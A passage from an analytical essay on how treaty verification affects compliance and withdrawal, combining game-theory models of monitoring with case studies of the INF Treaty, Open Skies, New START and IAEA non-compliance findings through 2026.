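- It can see its rivals' costs, which allows it to punish a cheat as harshly as possible.

More information about rivals' sales then doesn't help the firms detect cheating or plan. It only helps firms that cheat, so the firms must be more patient for the cartel to hold.

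One of their examples shows how much a cheat can gain from seeing its rivals' prices and sales. Selling abroad costs a firm 1 per unit, and demand in each market is either low (3) or high (4). Suppose demand has a 90% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. By their formulas, a firm that knows only total industry sales can expect a profit of about 1.07 from invading a foreign market whose demand it can't infer. If it sees every rival's prices and sales, it can undercut each rival by just the right amount, and its expected profit rises to 1.35. The victim notices the invasion in both cases.

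Arms control inspections could have the same effect if they revealed where the other side was weakest as well as whether it was complying. But the theorem assumes that the parties can already detect every violation, which is rarely true in arms control. When Sugaya and Wolitzky let some cheating go unnoticed in their model, an intermediate amount of transparency can be best. This supports withholding details that inspectors don't need, but not weakening detection.

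Knowing how the monitoring works can also help a state cheat. Chayes notes that international organisations buy time on satellites instead of owning them, and that a suspected state may learn when a satellite will pass and pause its forbidden work until the satellite has gone. *Information can wreck cooperation* (Kamada and Kominers, 2010) gives a theoretical example in which players may be able to sustain less cooperation when they learn more about what their opponents can observe.

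Better information can also weaken deterrence by making the victim hesitate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a country that several possible attackers might strike and that doesn't want to retaliate against the wrong one. If it detects more attacks but can't tell who carried them out, it can become more reluctant to retaliate, and attacks can increase. Refining a signal that is already strong enough to trigger retaliation can also backfire, because it may only reveal cases in which the evidence is too weak to act on. Deterrence is stronger if the country can commit to a response in advance, though it may still do better not to retaliate after signals that carry a high risk of error. Uncertainty about the culprit is mainly a problem for treaties with many parties, since in a two-party treaty a government that has complied knows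 whom to suspect.

### Three kinds of monitoring

Kandori's theorem is about what the parties get out of an agreement, not how long it lasts. An invented example can show both.

In a simple model, two parties each get a payoff of 2 a year if both comply. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets minus 1. Both get 0 if both cheat or after the agreement has ended. Each party values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff now. The agreement ends permanently at the first alarm. The probability of an alarm each year is $f$ if both comply and $q$ if either cheats.

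Let $V$ be the value of mutual compliance to one party, expressed as a yearly average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the current year has a weight of 0.1 in that average, and the future has a weight of 0.9 but is worth something only if there is no alarm. So $V = 0.1 \times 2 + 0.9(1-f)V$, which gives

$$V = \frac{0.1 \times 2}{1 - 0.9(1-f)}$$

A party that cheats gains 1 this year, which the weighting reduces to 0.1. In return, it raises the chance of losing the future by $q - f$. Compliance therefore holds if

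$$0.9(q-f)V \geq 0.1$$

| Monitoring | $f$ | $q$ | $V$ if both comply | Expected loss from cheating | What the parties do | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.91 | 0.009 | Both cheat | 100 years |
| Sensitive but error-prone | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.56 | Both comply | 20 years |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.81 | Both comply | 100 years |

The agreement's average life in years is 1 divided by the yearly chance of an alarm, which depends on how the parties behave. With almost no monitoring, both cheat and the chance is 1 per cent, so the agreement lasts 100 years on average. It is worthless to both parties, but neither would gain by leaving, because mutual cheating and collapse are both worth 0 to them.

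With error-prone monitoring, the parties really do restrain themselves for 20 years on average. Nobody cheats, so every alarm that ends such an agreement is false. A historian who saw the alarm and then the collapse might wrongly conclude that inspectors had exposed a violation.

These regimes fit Blackwell's ranking. Reversing the accurate monitors' yearly report at random about 4 per cent of the time would produce exactly the error-prone regime, and much heavier noise would produce the almost blind one. As monitoring improves, each party's average payoff rises from 0 to 1.38 and then to 1.83, consistent with Kandori's theorem, while the agreement's average life falls from 100 years to 20 and then returns to 100. More informative monitoring can therefore make an agreement more valuable but shorter-lived, and still better monitoring can restore the lost years.

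False alarms can end an agreement that both sides are keeping, and they also weaken deterrence. A state has less to lose by cheating if the agreement is likely to collapse anyway. With $f$ at 0.01, compliance holds if monitors have at least a 7 per cent chance of detecting cheating in a given year, but with $f$ at 0.05 they need at least a 13 per cent chance. Baliga and colleagues likewise find in their model that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence.

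The example includes only the deterrent effect of monitoring. In equilibrium, each party knows whether the other is complying, so neither leaves because of an unfounded suspicion. If such exits were common, good monitoring would have another advantage over almost no monitoring.

### Does one alarm have to end everything?

The error-prone agreement is short-lived because a single alarm ends it. Suppose the parties keep the same monitors but leave after only one alarm in five, chosen at random. The yearly chance of collapse is then 0.01 if both comply and 0.1 if anyone cheats. The expected loss from cheating is about 0.15, which is still more than the gain of 0.1, so both comply and the agreement lasts 100 years on average instead of 20. They can't relax the rule much further, because if they left after fewer than about one alarm in eight, the gain from cheating would exceed the expected loss.

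The two parties must sometimes leave the agreement after an alarm, even though both know that neither has cheated, because each would cheat if it expected the other to ignore every alarm. Kim and Obara note that when players all respond in the same way, the need for group punishments that harm everyone usually prevents them from achieving the best outcome. Real governments wouldn't decide at random whether to leave. They can investigate an alarm or choose a response milder than exit, which could preserve deterrence with less harm.

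In laboratory experiments, people don't follow a strict one-alarm rule either. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either perfect information about past moves, a noisy signal that both players saw, or a noisy signal that each saw privately. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three versions and were more lenient with private noisy signals than with perfect information. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016) found that many subjects used a generous form of tit-for-tat, in which a player sometimes cooperates after an apparent defection. Subjects retaliated more when the signals were accurate, although equilibrium theory predicts the opposite. If governments behave this way, better monitoring would produce fewer false alarms but make each alarm more likely to end the agreement, so it would extend the agreement's life by less than the example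 suggests.

Governments also influence the number of false alarms by deciding how much evidence they need before making an accusation. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, observes that a government could catch every violation by accusing the other side on any evidence at all. But it would also accuse the other side every time it was innocent, and the treaty would collapse. A better verification system lets a government set a standard of evidence that catches more violations with fewer false accusations.

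O'Neill wrote in response to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. He showed that a better system can leave a government less certain, after a suspicious report, that the other side has cheated, because the other side is less likely to cheat when monitoring is better. Suppose a government using the error-prone system in the example starts with a 30 per cent expectation of cheating. An alarm is ten times as likely when someone cheats, so it raises the government's estimate to 81 per cent. With the accurate system, an alarm is fifty times as likely when someone cheats. But if that system deters so well that the government starts with an expectation of only 2 per cent, an alarm raises the estimate to 51 per cent, and a government that withdrew at every alarm would be wrong about half the time.

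Early doubts about the INF Treaty show that governments can tolerate this kind of ambiguity. According to O'Neill, in 1990 American sources worried that the Soviet Union's declared inventory didn't match the CIA's records of missile production, and someone apparently sighted Soviet missiles outside the area where the treaty allowed them. The treaty remained in force for another 29 years.

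## Did verification bring down the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and New START?

The INF Treaty survived the doubts of 1990, but a later dispute about a Russian cruise missile ended it. The Open Skies Treaty and New START also relied on extensive verification, and the United States formally accused Russia of breaching both. Both countries have since left Open Skies, and New START expired in February 2026. Whether verification is to blame depends on how each breach came to light, whether anyone would have known about it without the treaty's own verification, and whether it was the reason a government left.

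### The 9M729 missile

American and Soviet (later Russian) teams carried out 851 inspections under the INF Treaty between 1988 and 2001, when the right to inspect lapsed under Article XI. The 9M729, the Russian missile that caused the dispute over the treaty and that NATO calls the SSC-8, came after the inspections had ended.

In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave a detailed public account of how Russia developed the 9M729 missile. The Congressional Research Service summarises his account. Russia probably began developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s and had finished a full series of flight tests by 2015. The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, so a party could legally test a missile at a banned range from a fixed launcher if it planned to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres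 from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile ground launcher.

American intelligence connected the two. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, seven years after the last inspection, and the Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011. *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019), the British House of Commons Defence Committee's report on the treaty's collapse, says American diplomats were pressing Russia about the activity by May 2013 and raised it with NATO allies in January 2014. The State Department publicly accused Russia in its annual compliance report that July, but didn't name the missile or describe its evidence. Russia called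 the charge unsupported.

The treaty had a forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, but the United States didn't ask for a meeting until October 2016, its first request since 2003. The two sides met in November 2016 without resolving the dispute, and Russia apparently deployed the missile the following month. A year later the United States published the missile's Russian name. Russia, which until then had denied that the missile existed, now admitted that it did but said it couldn't fly far enough to break the treaty. The commission met again in December 2017 and still didn't resolve the dispute.

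The INF Treaty is a poor example of inspectors finding something that governments would have preferred not to know, because no inspectors were at work when the United States learned of Russia's violation. The treaty may have helped a little, since its ban on interfering with satellites was still in force. But American intelligence agencies would have watched Russian missile tests even under a treaty with no verification.

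### Would inspections have saved the INF Treaty?

The British committee concluded instead that the treaty had too little verification. It called the time limit on inspections a flaw that gave Russia an opportunity to cheat after 2001. In *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Darya Dolzikova argues that a right to inspect at short notice would have made it hard for Moscow to deny the violation. She thinks that if inspectors had gone in within a year of the first suspicions, the two governments might have settled the matter before it became public and before Russia had deployed anything.

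The dates fit the committee's view, since the secret programme seems to have begun after the inspections ended. But inspectors would have had trouble with this missile, because they can measure a missile without learning how far it flies. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which a party had tested it, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its standard design before running out of fuel. Russia said that it had fired the 9M729 to its maximum range in September 2017 and that the missile had covered less than 480 kilometres. A single flight is weak evidence of a cruise missile's range, because whoever launches the missile can give it less fuel or end its flight early.

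American officials made a similar point in January 2019, when Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it couldn't reach the forbidden range. In return, Russia wanted the United States to demonstrate that its missile-defence launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned missiles. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, replied that an inspection wouldn't let the United States confirm how far the missile could travel, and that Russia would have to destroy it. She was turning down an offer, so she had a motive to play down what inspectors could learn, but her technical objection applies equally to an inspection in 2009. Russia later said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than a similar, legal missile because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system. Inspectors in 2009 might have found the extra length, but Russia could have given them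 the same explanation.

Slow detection doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. Dolzikova dates the first American suspicions to 2013. If the press reports of 2008 are right, the United States had worrying evidence for about five years before the diplomatic exchanges she describes.

Inspections could have helped more with proof. Dolzikova notes that evidence from a site visit would have spared the United States from revealing intelligence sources and methods. Proof mattered because even friendly governments took years to persuade. In July 2018, four years after the United States made its finding public, NATO said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". Its foreign ministers endorsed the finding without qualification that December, after the United States released much more detail.

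Inspections also couldn't have removed some of Russia's reasons for wanting the missile. Commentators cited by the committee say Vladimir Putin and his advisers were considering withdrawal as early as 2000, while inspections were still going on. Frank Miller, a retired American official, told the committee that Russia had repeatedly raised the treaty's future with the George W. Bush administration, which rejected any suggestion of ending it. In a speech in Munich in 2007, Putin complained that North and South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel all had missiles that only Russia and the United States were forbidden to build. That year, Russia proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the treaty, but found no support.

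Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, see these changes as the root cause of the collapse. When the treaty was new, American analysts thought that only eight countries could produce missiles with a range of more than 300 kilometres, alone or with limited help. As more countries acquired them, a worldwide ban on two powers looked worse to Moscow and later to Washington, and the treaty had no good way to adapt. Anderson and Nelson say that the Kremlin decided to cheat after its 2007 proposal failed. That order of events is doubtful if Coats was right that secret development began by the mid-2000s, because Russia may then have been working on the missile while still asking for a legal way to have one.

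Russia could also have used the INF Treaty's withdrawal clause. Cheating in secret had an advantage over withdrawing because the United States remained bound by the treaty. If continued inspections had made secrecy impossible, Russia might have given up the missile, or it might have withdrawn openly a decade before the treaty actually ended. In the second case, inspections would have improved compliance and shortened the treaty's life without exposing any violation. Nobody can say which was more likely, so even if inspections would have deterred the cheating, they might not have saved the treaty.

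### Why Washington left in 2019

The State Department repeated its finding every year from 2014 to 2018, and for most of that time the United States stayed in the treaty. President Obama wrote to Putin offering talks, and his officials kept saying that the treaty served American interests. The Trump administration reviewed the question for much of 2017 and reached the same conclusion. James Mattis, the defence secretary, had told senators early that year that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. In December the administration announced sanctions on the companies that made the missile and began research, within the treaty's limits, on an American equivalent. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. Congress went further and ordered the Pentagon to set up a programme to develop a missile of the banned range.

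Trump reversed this policy on 20 October 2018, when he said the United States would withdraw. He cited Russia's violation and the fact that China, which was building up missiles of this kind, was not a party. On 4 December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Russia didn't, and the United States then gave formal notice of withdrawal.

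The British committee rejected the claim that Washington had wanted the treaty to collapse so that it could put missiles in Asia, noting that the United States had offered at every stage to keep the treaty if Russia returned to compliance. That argument is reasonable for 2014 or 2017 but weaker for December 2018. By then the United States was asking Russia to destroy a missile that Russia insisted was legal and had already given to several battalions, so Washington ran little risk of having to honour its offer. Trump himself had also named China as a reason for leaving the treaty.

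Anderson and Nelson's account fits the timing better. They say Russia's violation set off the crisis, but both governments had by then come to value the treaty less. The missile's spread from a test range to operational units may also have changed American minds. Mattis, who had played down the missile's military value, called the situation "untenable" in October 2018, shortly before Trump's announcement.

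The finding that Russia had violated the INF Treaty was probably one cause of the American exit. It gave the United States a legal argument and eventually won over its allies, which China's missiles could not have done. But two administrations had stayed in the treaty for four years despite the finding, and American intelligence would have found the evidence under almost any treaty. So the treaty's verification probably did little to expose the violation, and the exposure only partly explains the exit.

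### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty allows its parties to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory at short notice, using agreed sensors, and they share the resulting images. Twenty-odd countries signed it in 1992, and it came into force in 2002. Because the treaty only provides for monitoring and limits no weapons, the obvious way to violate it is to obstruct a flight.

The United States accused Russia of restricting flights under the Open Skies Treaty in two places. One was Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, where from 2014 Russia limited observation flights to 500 kilometres. The other was a strip 10 kilometres wide along the borders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia. The treaty keeps aircraft 10 kilometres from the border of a country that isn't a party, and Russia, unlike most governments, regards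 the two regions as independent countries. The second dispute was therefore about the status of Georgian territory, which observation flights could not resolve.

Nobody had to discover these breaches, because Russia announced the restrictions and any country that proposed a longer route learned that it couldn't fly it. It makes little sense to ask whether the breaches would have been known without the treaty's verification, since without the treaty there would have been no right to fly for Russia to violate.

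The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian non-compliance, and left that November. Russia's restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad don't seem to have been a sufficient reason, since European parties had the same complaint and stayed. The Trump administration was also abandoning arms control commitments more generally. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, written during the notice period, mentions the exit alongside the administration's reluctance to extend New START and its hints about resuming nuclear tests. Withdrawal didn't lift the restrictions over Kaliningrad, and it ended American observation flights over the rest of Russia.

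Russia left the treaty in December 2021 for a different reason. Moscow said the American departure had upset the treaty's balance, and it sought but didn't get guarantees that the remaining NATO members wouldn't pass their images of Russia to Washington. The treaty remains in force among the other parties, most of them European, but it no longer covers the two countries whose forces it was mainly meant to monitor.

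### New START

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites are good at finding silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the parties exchanged declarations and checked samples of them.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the two sides checked each other's warhead numbers. Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. It also notified the other when a missile moved in or out of deployment. When inspectors arrived at a base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year, which is a small sample, but a host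 that lied about any missile risked the inspectors picking it.

New START inspections stopped for reasons unrelated to cheating. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, both countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and began discussing how to resume them in mid-2021, without reaching agreement. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred inspections of its sites, saying its own inspectors faced obstacles in reaching American ones. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* describes the move as a protest against American support for Ukraine. Russia then called off a November meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides dealt with problems under the treaty.

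On 31 January 2023, the State Department reported that it couldn't certify Russian compliance with New START because Russia was refusing inspections. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it required the administration to report by 31 January every year and either certify compliance or explain what was wrong. The 2023 report was the first time the United States had accused Russia of violating the treaty since it took effect in 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In it, the department also judged that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had been too small to matter militarily.

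Putin announced the suspension three weeks later. Russia had already been refusing inspections for almost six months before the finding, so the finding probably did not provoke him. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) gives his stated reasons as British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to bring about Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. Russia said that it would keep observing the treaty's limits.

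The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its own data update that March and stopped sending most notifications in June. By the end of 2024 the State Department had found Russia in breach of five duties: to admit inspectors, hold commission meetings, send notifications, update its data, and discuss which missile-test data the two sides would exchange. It had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the warhead limit on a large scale, though Russia might have gone slightly over it for part of the year. It didn't judge that any of this threatened American national security.

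The United States did not then withdraw. New START expired on 5 February 2026 because the two governments had used the one extension the treaty allowed, for five years, in 2021. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump declined on the day the treaty expired. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, US agree nuclear arms talks need to start soon* quotes his post, in which he called New START a badly negotiated deal that, "aside from everything else, is being grossly violated", and proposed a new and better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, his under secretary for arms control, emphasized other objections. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, he says that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", given China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START didn't cover. By that reasoning,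 the United States would have refused to prolong the limits even if Russia had admitted every inspector.

Little has replaced the treaty. The Kremlin said Russian and American negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed that talks should start quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 11 February Russia promised to respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with Washington alone or with China as well, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Moscow daily Kommersant. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*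 (2026) that there were still no negotiations in December.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that the two countries still carry out several older measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, including notifying each other before missile launches. It also suggests that China might accept a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but warns that such a cap could become unstable without formal verification. Russia's February promise has the same weakness, because if either side put extra warheads on its existing missiles, the other would have no inspectors to count them.

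### When a party breaks the monitoring rules

The verification rules of Open Skies and New START required the parties to admit aircraft or inspectors, send data and attend meetings, and Russia broke those rules. The usual argument about exposure leaves out this kind of failure, which can't happen to a treaty without verification.

Detection ($d$ in the earlier formula) is also close to certain for breaches of this kind. A government may hide a missile for years, but if it turns away an inspector, the inspector's government will know. For New START, exposure ($e$) was close to certain too, because American law required the administration to tell the Senate about such a breach within months.

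In the earlier example, the chance of a detected violation stayed at 8 per cent if verification cut violations to 10 per cent. Monitoring duties add to that chance. Let $v_m$ be the chance that a party breaks a monitoring duty over the same period, and $v_c$ the chance that it breaks the treaty's central limits. If the two are independent,

$$P(\text{some detected breach}) = 1 - (1 - v_c d)(1 - v_m)$$

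With $v_c$ at 10 per cent, $d$ at 80 per cent and $v_m$ at an invented 15 per cent, the result is about 22 per cent. The parties keep the central limits far better than they would without verification, yet they are almost three times as likely to face a proven breach of something. (In practice the two breaches would often go together, since a cheat has more reason to keep inspectors out, and the figure would then be somewhat lower.)

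Whether such a breach ends the treaty depends partly on what the other side thinks it means. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating on the limits, and that a cheat would refuse inspectors 60 per cent of the time. In calm years an honest state might refuse them 2 per cent of the time, so a refusal would raise the government's estimate of the chance of cheating to 77 per cent. During a bitter quarrel about something else, an honest state might refuse 30 per cent of the time, so a refusal would raise the estimate only to 18 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but they help to explain why Washington could accuse Russia of breaking New START's inspection rules while remaining fairly relaxed about Russia's warheads.

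Without inspections and data, the State Department eventually could not say whether Russia was keeping New START's central limit of 1,550 warheads, because Russia's last declaration had put it close to that number. Russia had begun refusing inspections as a protest, but its refusal led to a "serious compliance concern" about the limit itself. The loss of inspections would have mattered less if Russia had been several hundred warheads below the limit.

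Retaliation reduces monitoring further, though it can put pressure on a violator without abandoning the treaty. The United States did this to Russia by withholding its own data under New START and by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii under Open Skies.

Inspections, unlike satellite monitoring, require governments to cooperate on flights, visas and escorts. A pandemic or a war can interrupt them even if neither side wants to cheat. Intrusive verification therefore makes a treaty vulnerable to disputes unrelated to its subject, as happened with New START after Russia invaded Ukraine.

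New START's verification duties may also have protected its limits. Russia wanted to punish the United States for supporting Ukraine, and it could do so by stopping inspections while promising to keep its warheads under the ceiling. If the treaty had contained only the ceiling, Russia would have had nothing else to suspend. Russia's motives are unknown, and it might have kept the limits anyway to avoid paying for an arms race. But in the three years between the suspension and the treaty's expiry, Russia openly broke the monitoring rules and, as far as American intelligence could tell, either stayed within the warhead limit or exceeded it only slightly.

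## How often does a documented violation lead to withdrawal, and what decides it?

To estimate how often a documented violation leads to withdrawal, one has to count the violations after which every party stayed, not just the memorable cases, such as the INF Treaty, in which an agreement collapsed after an accusation of cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a useful record of violations after which every party stayed, because its 35-member Board of Governors has made formal findings about individual countries since 1991.

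### The Board's findings

States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must sign a safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors check all their nuclear material. The IAEA's Board of Governors can find that a state isn't complying with this agreement. It has no authority to decide whether the state has broken the NPT itself, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, explains in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020).

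A finding of non-compliance usually takes a long time. If the IAEA inspectors' results don't match a state's declarations, the state first gets a chance to explain. If it can't, the Director General reports to the IAEA Board, sometimes without using the word "non-compliance". The Board may then ask for more cooperation, make a finding, or report the state to the UN Security Council, either for action or only for information. Iran first came before the Board in March 2003. The Board found it in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

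Heinonen covers the cases up to 2020. The Board made a seventh finding on 12 June 2025, when it declared that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material amounted to non-compliance, according to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025).

| Finding | How the breach came to light | What the state did | What others did |
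|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Outside information, then inspections that the Security Council ordered after the Gulf War | Stayed in the NPT | Dismantled the programme; the US and its allies invaded in 2003 |
| Romania, June 1992 | A new government reported its predecessor's laboratory work | Stayed; invited a special inspection | Informed the Security Council; no penalty |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Inspectors found inconsistencies in its declaration | Gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it; announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 | Negotiated a freeze in 1994; imposed sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test |
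| Libya, March 2004 | Libya disclosed its programme | Stayed; gave up the programme | Commended its cooperation |
| Iran, September 2005 | Public reports of secret facilities | Stayed; refused to halt the disputed work | Imposed sanctions, then negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Syria, June 2011 | Outside information about a building Israel had bombed | Stayed; refused wider access | The Security Council took no action |
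| Iran, June 2025 | Inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites | Stayed; kept inspectors out of bombed sites | Israel and the US attacked; the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026 |

The list depends on how strictly non-compliance is defined. A stricter count would leave out Romania, because the Board passed no resolution on it and the Board's chair only took note of a report of non-compliance by the former regime. A looser count would add South Korea and Egypt, which also failed to report nuclear work, though the Board never reported them to the Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* describes both as "effectively cases of non-compliance". Heinonen's summary table gives a date for a Board conclusion of non-compliance in all eight cases he covers, but his text says the Board reached that conclusion in only four.

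The table also groups later resolutions about the same dispute with the original finding. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that the Board's June 2026 resolution expressed regret that Iran had not remedied the non-compliance found a year earlier. The four governments that proposed the resolution also dated the finding to 2025, in a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates a finding against Iran to June 2026.

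### One exit in seven

Only North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, which is one exit in seven findings (14 per cent). The rate is one in six (17 per cent) on the stricter count and one in nine (11 per cent) on the looser one.

In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections. In 2020 investigators from the convention's organisation concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but Syria remained a party. Including this finding brings the share of findings that led to withdrawal to one in eight.

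In all these cases, the state that might have left was the violator, whereas the accuser left the INF Treaty. No other government withdrew from the NPT in response to any of the seven findings.

Seven cases are too few to estimate either figure precisely. If half of all such findings led to exit, the chance of seeing at most one exit in seven would still be about 6 per cent. If only 2 per cent did, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 13 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 58 per cent, and it assumes that the cases are independent, which the two Iranian findings are not. Even if accusers left after 35 per cent of findings, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no exits in seven.

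Between their first findings and December 2026, the six states spent a combined total of about 139 years in the NPT, counting North Korea only up to January 2003. One of them withdrew in that time, a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year. Roughly half of those years came after Iraq, Romania and Libya had cleared up their breaches, and excluding those years raises the rate to about 1.5 per cent.

North Korea is also the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, so the withdrawal rate among parties with no finding against them is zero. Findings and withdrawals seem to go together, but a government that wants nuclear weapons has reason both to break its safeguards agreement and to leave the treaty, whether or not inspectors visit.

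The six states also differed in how much they stood to lose by staying. Romania's new government was reporting an experiment from 1985. Libya had renounced its programme before the Board met. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had ordered it to reaffirm its NPT obligations unconditionally. Israel had destroyed the Syrian building almost four years before the Board found that it had been an undeclared reactor. Only North Korea and Iran still had large nuclear programmes that they wanted to keep. One of the three findings against those two led to an exit. That fraction deserves little trust, because it is easy to choose such a category once the outcomes are known, but it is more relevant than one in seven to a government caught with something valuable.

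The Board's caution may make formal findings look safer than they are, because the breaches that reach a finding may be the ones that seemed safer to expose, as with the nuclear programmes that Washington chose to publicise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the Board passed a series of resolutions from June 2020 asking Iran to answer questions about possible undeclared nuclear work, but made no formal finding until June 2025.

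### North Korea

North Korea provides the best evidence in this record that inspections can shorten a state's membership of a treaty. It joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement until 1992, so for seven years there were no full inspections and no formal finding against it. Once the agreement took effect, inspectors found that North Korea's declaration didn't match their own evidence about its separation of plutonium, a material for bombs. North Korea failed to explain the inconsistencies and refused a special inspection. In February 1993 the Board declared that access was "essential and urgent", and in March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal.

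The Board made its formal finding on 1 April, after North Korea had given notice of withdrawal, so the finding can't have provoked that first attempt to leave. The demand for access probably did. In SIPRI's study, Allan Krass wrote in the 1980s that no state would ever knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. A state with a violation to hide therefore has to obstruct the inspectors or leave the treaty, and North Korea did both.

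North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, promising to freeze its plutonium reactors and stay in the NPT in return for new reactors of a different type, and inspectors monitored the freeze. In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the year and announced its withdrawal in January 2003, almost ten years after the original finding. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

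Without inspections, North Korea might well have remained a nominal member of the NPT while it built its weapons, so inspections probably did lead to its withdrawal. They also led to the freeze, which held back the plutonium programme for about eight years, and the accusation that preceded the final exit came from the United States, not the inspectors.

There are too few cases to tell whether violations that inspectors discover are more likely to end in exit than other violations. Heinonen says that routine safeguards work uncovered only two of his eight cases, North Korea's and Egypt's. Three states reported themselves, and outside information exposed the other three. If the uranium traces in Iran are added as a ninth case, inspectors discovered three violations, one of which was followed by exit, while none of the other six were. That pattern fits the claim that verification leads to exit,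 but a single exit assigned at random among the nine cases would fall among those three a third of the time.

### Iran's position in December 2026

Iran was still a party to the NPT at the start of December 2026, although the IAEA could no longer verify much of its nuclear material. On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman said the government had not decided to withdraw, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had earlier said Iran might leave if military attacks resumed. Members of parliament had registered at least ten withdrawal bills, according to a member cited by Iran's Mehr news agency. The chairman of the parliamentary security committee said members would pass one urgently, but only after the country's leadership had decided to withdraw, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation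 on NPT withdrawal*.

It is hard to attribute Iran's threats to the Board's finding, because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the Board voted on 12 June 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspections stopped when the attacks began. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament then ordered the government to suspend cooperation with the agency, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour. Iran later readmitted inspectors to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones.

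A second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. In Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), Rezaei says the decision depends on Washington's conduct and doesn't mention the IAEA's finding. The Iranian news agency ABNA describes a bill that would provide for "automatic withdrawal" after an attack on nuclear facilities, without waiting for a parliamentary vote. If Iran leaves, the record will show a withdrawal that followed a documented violation, and someone who knows only the dates of the finding and the withdrawal will probably overestimate how much the violation had to do with it.

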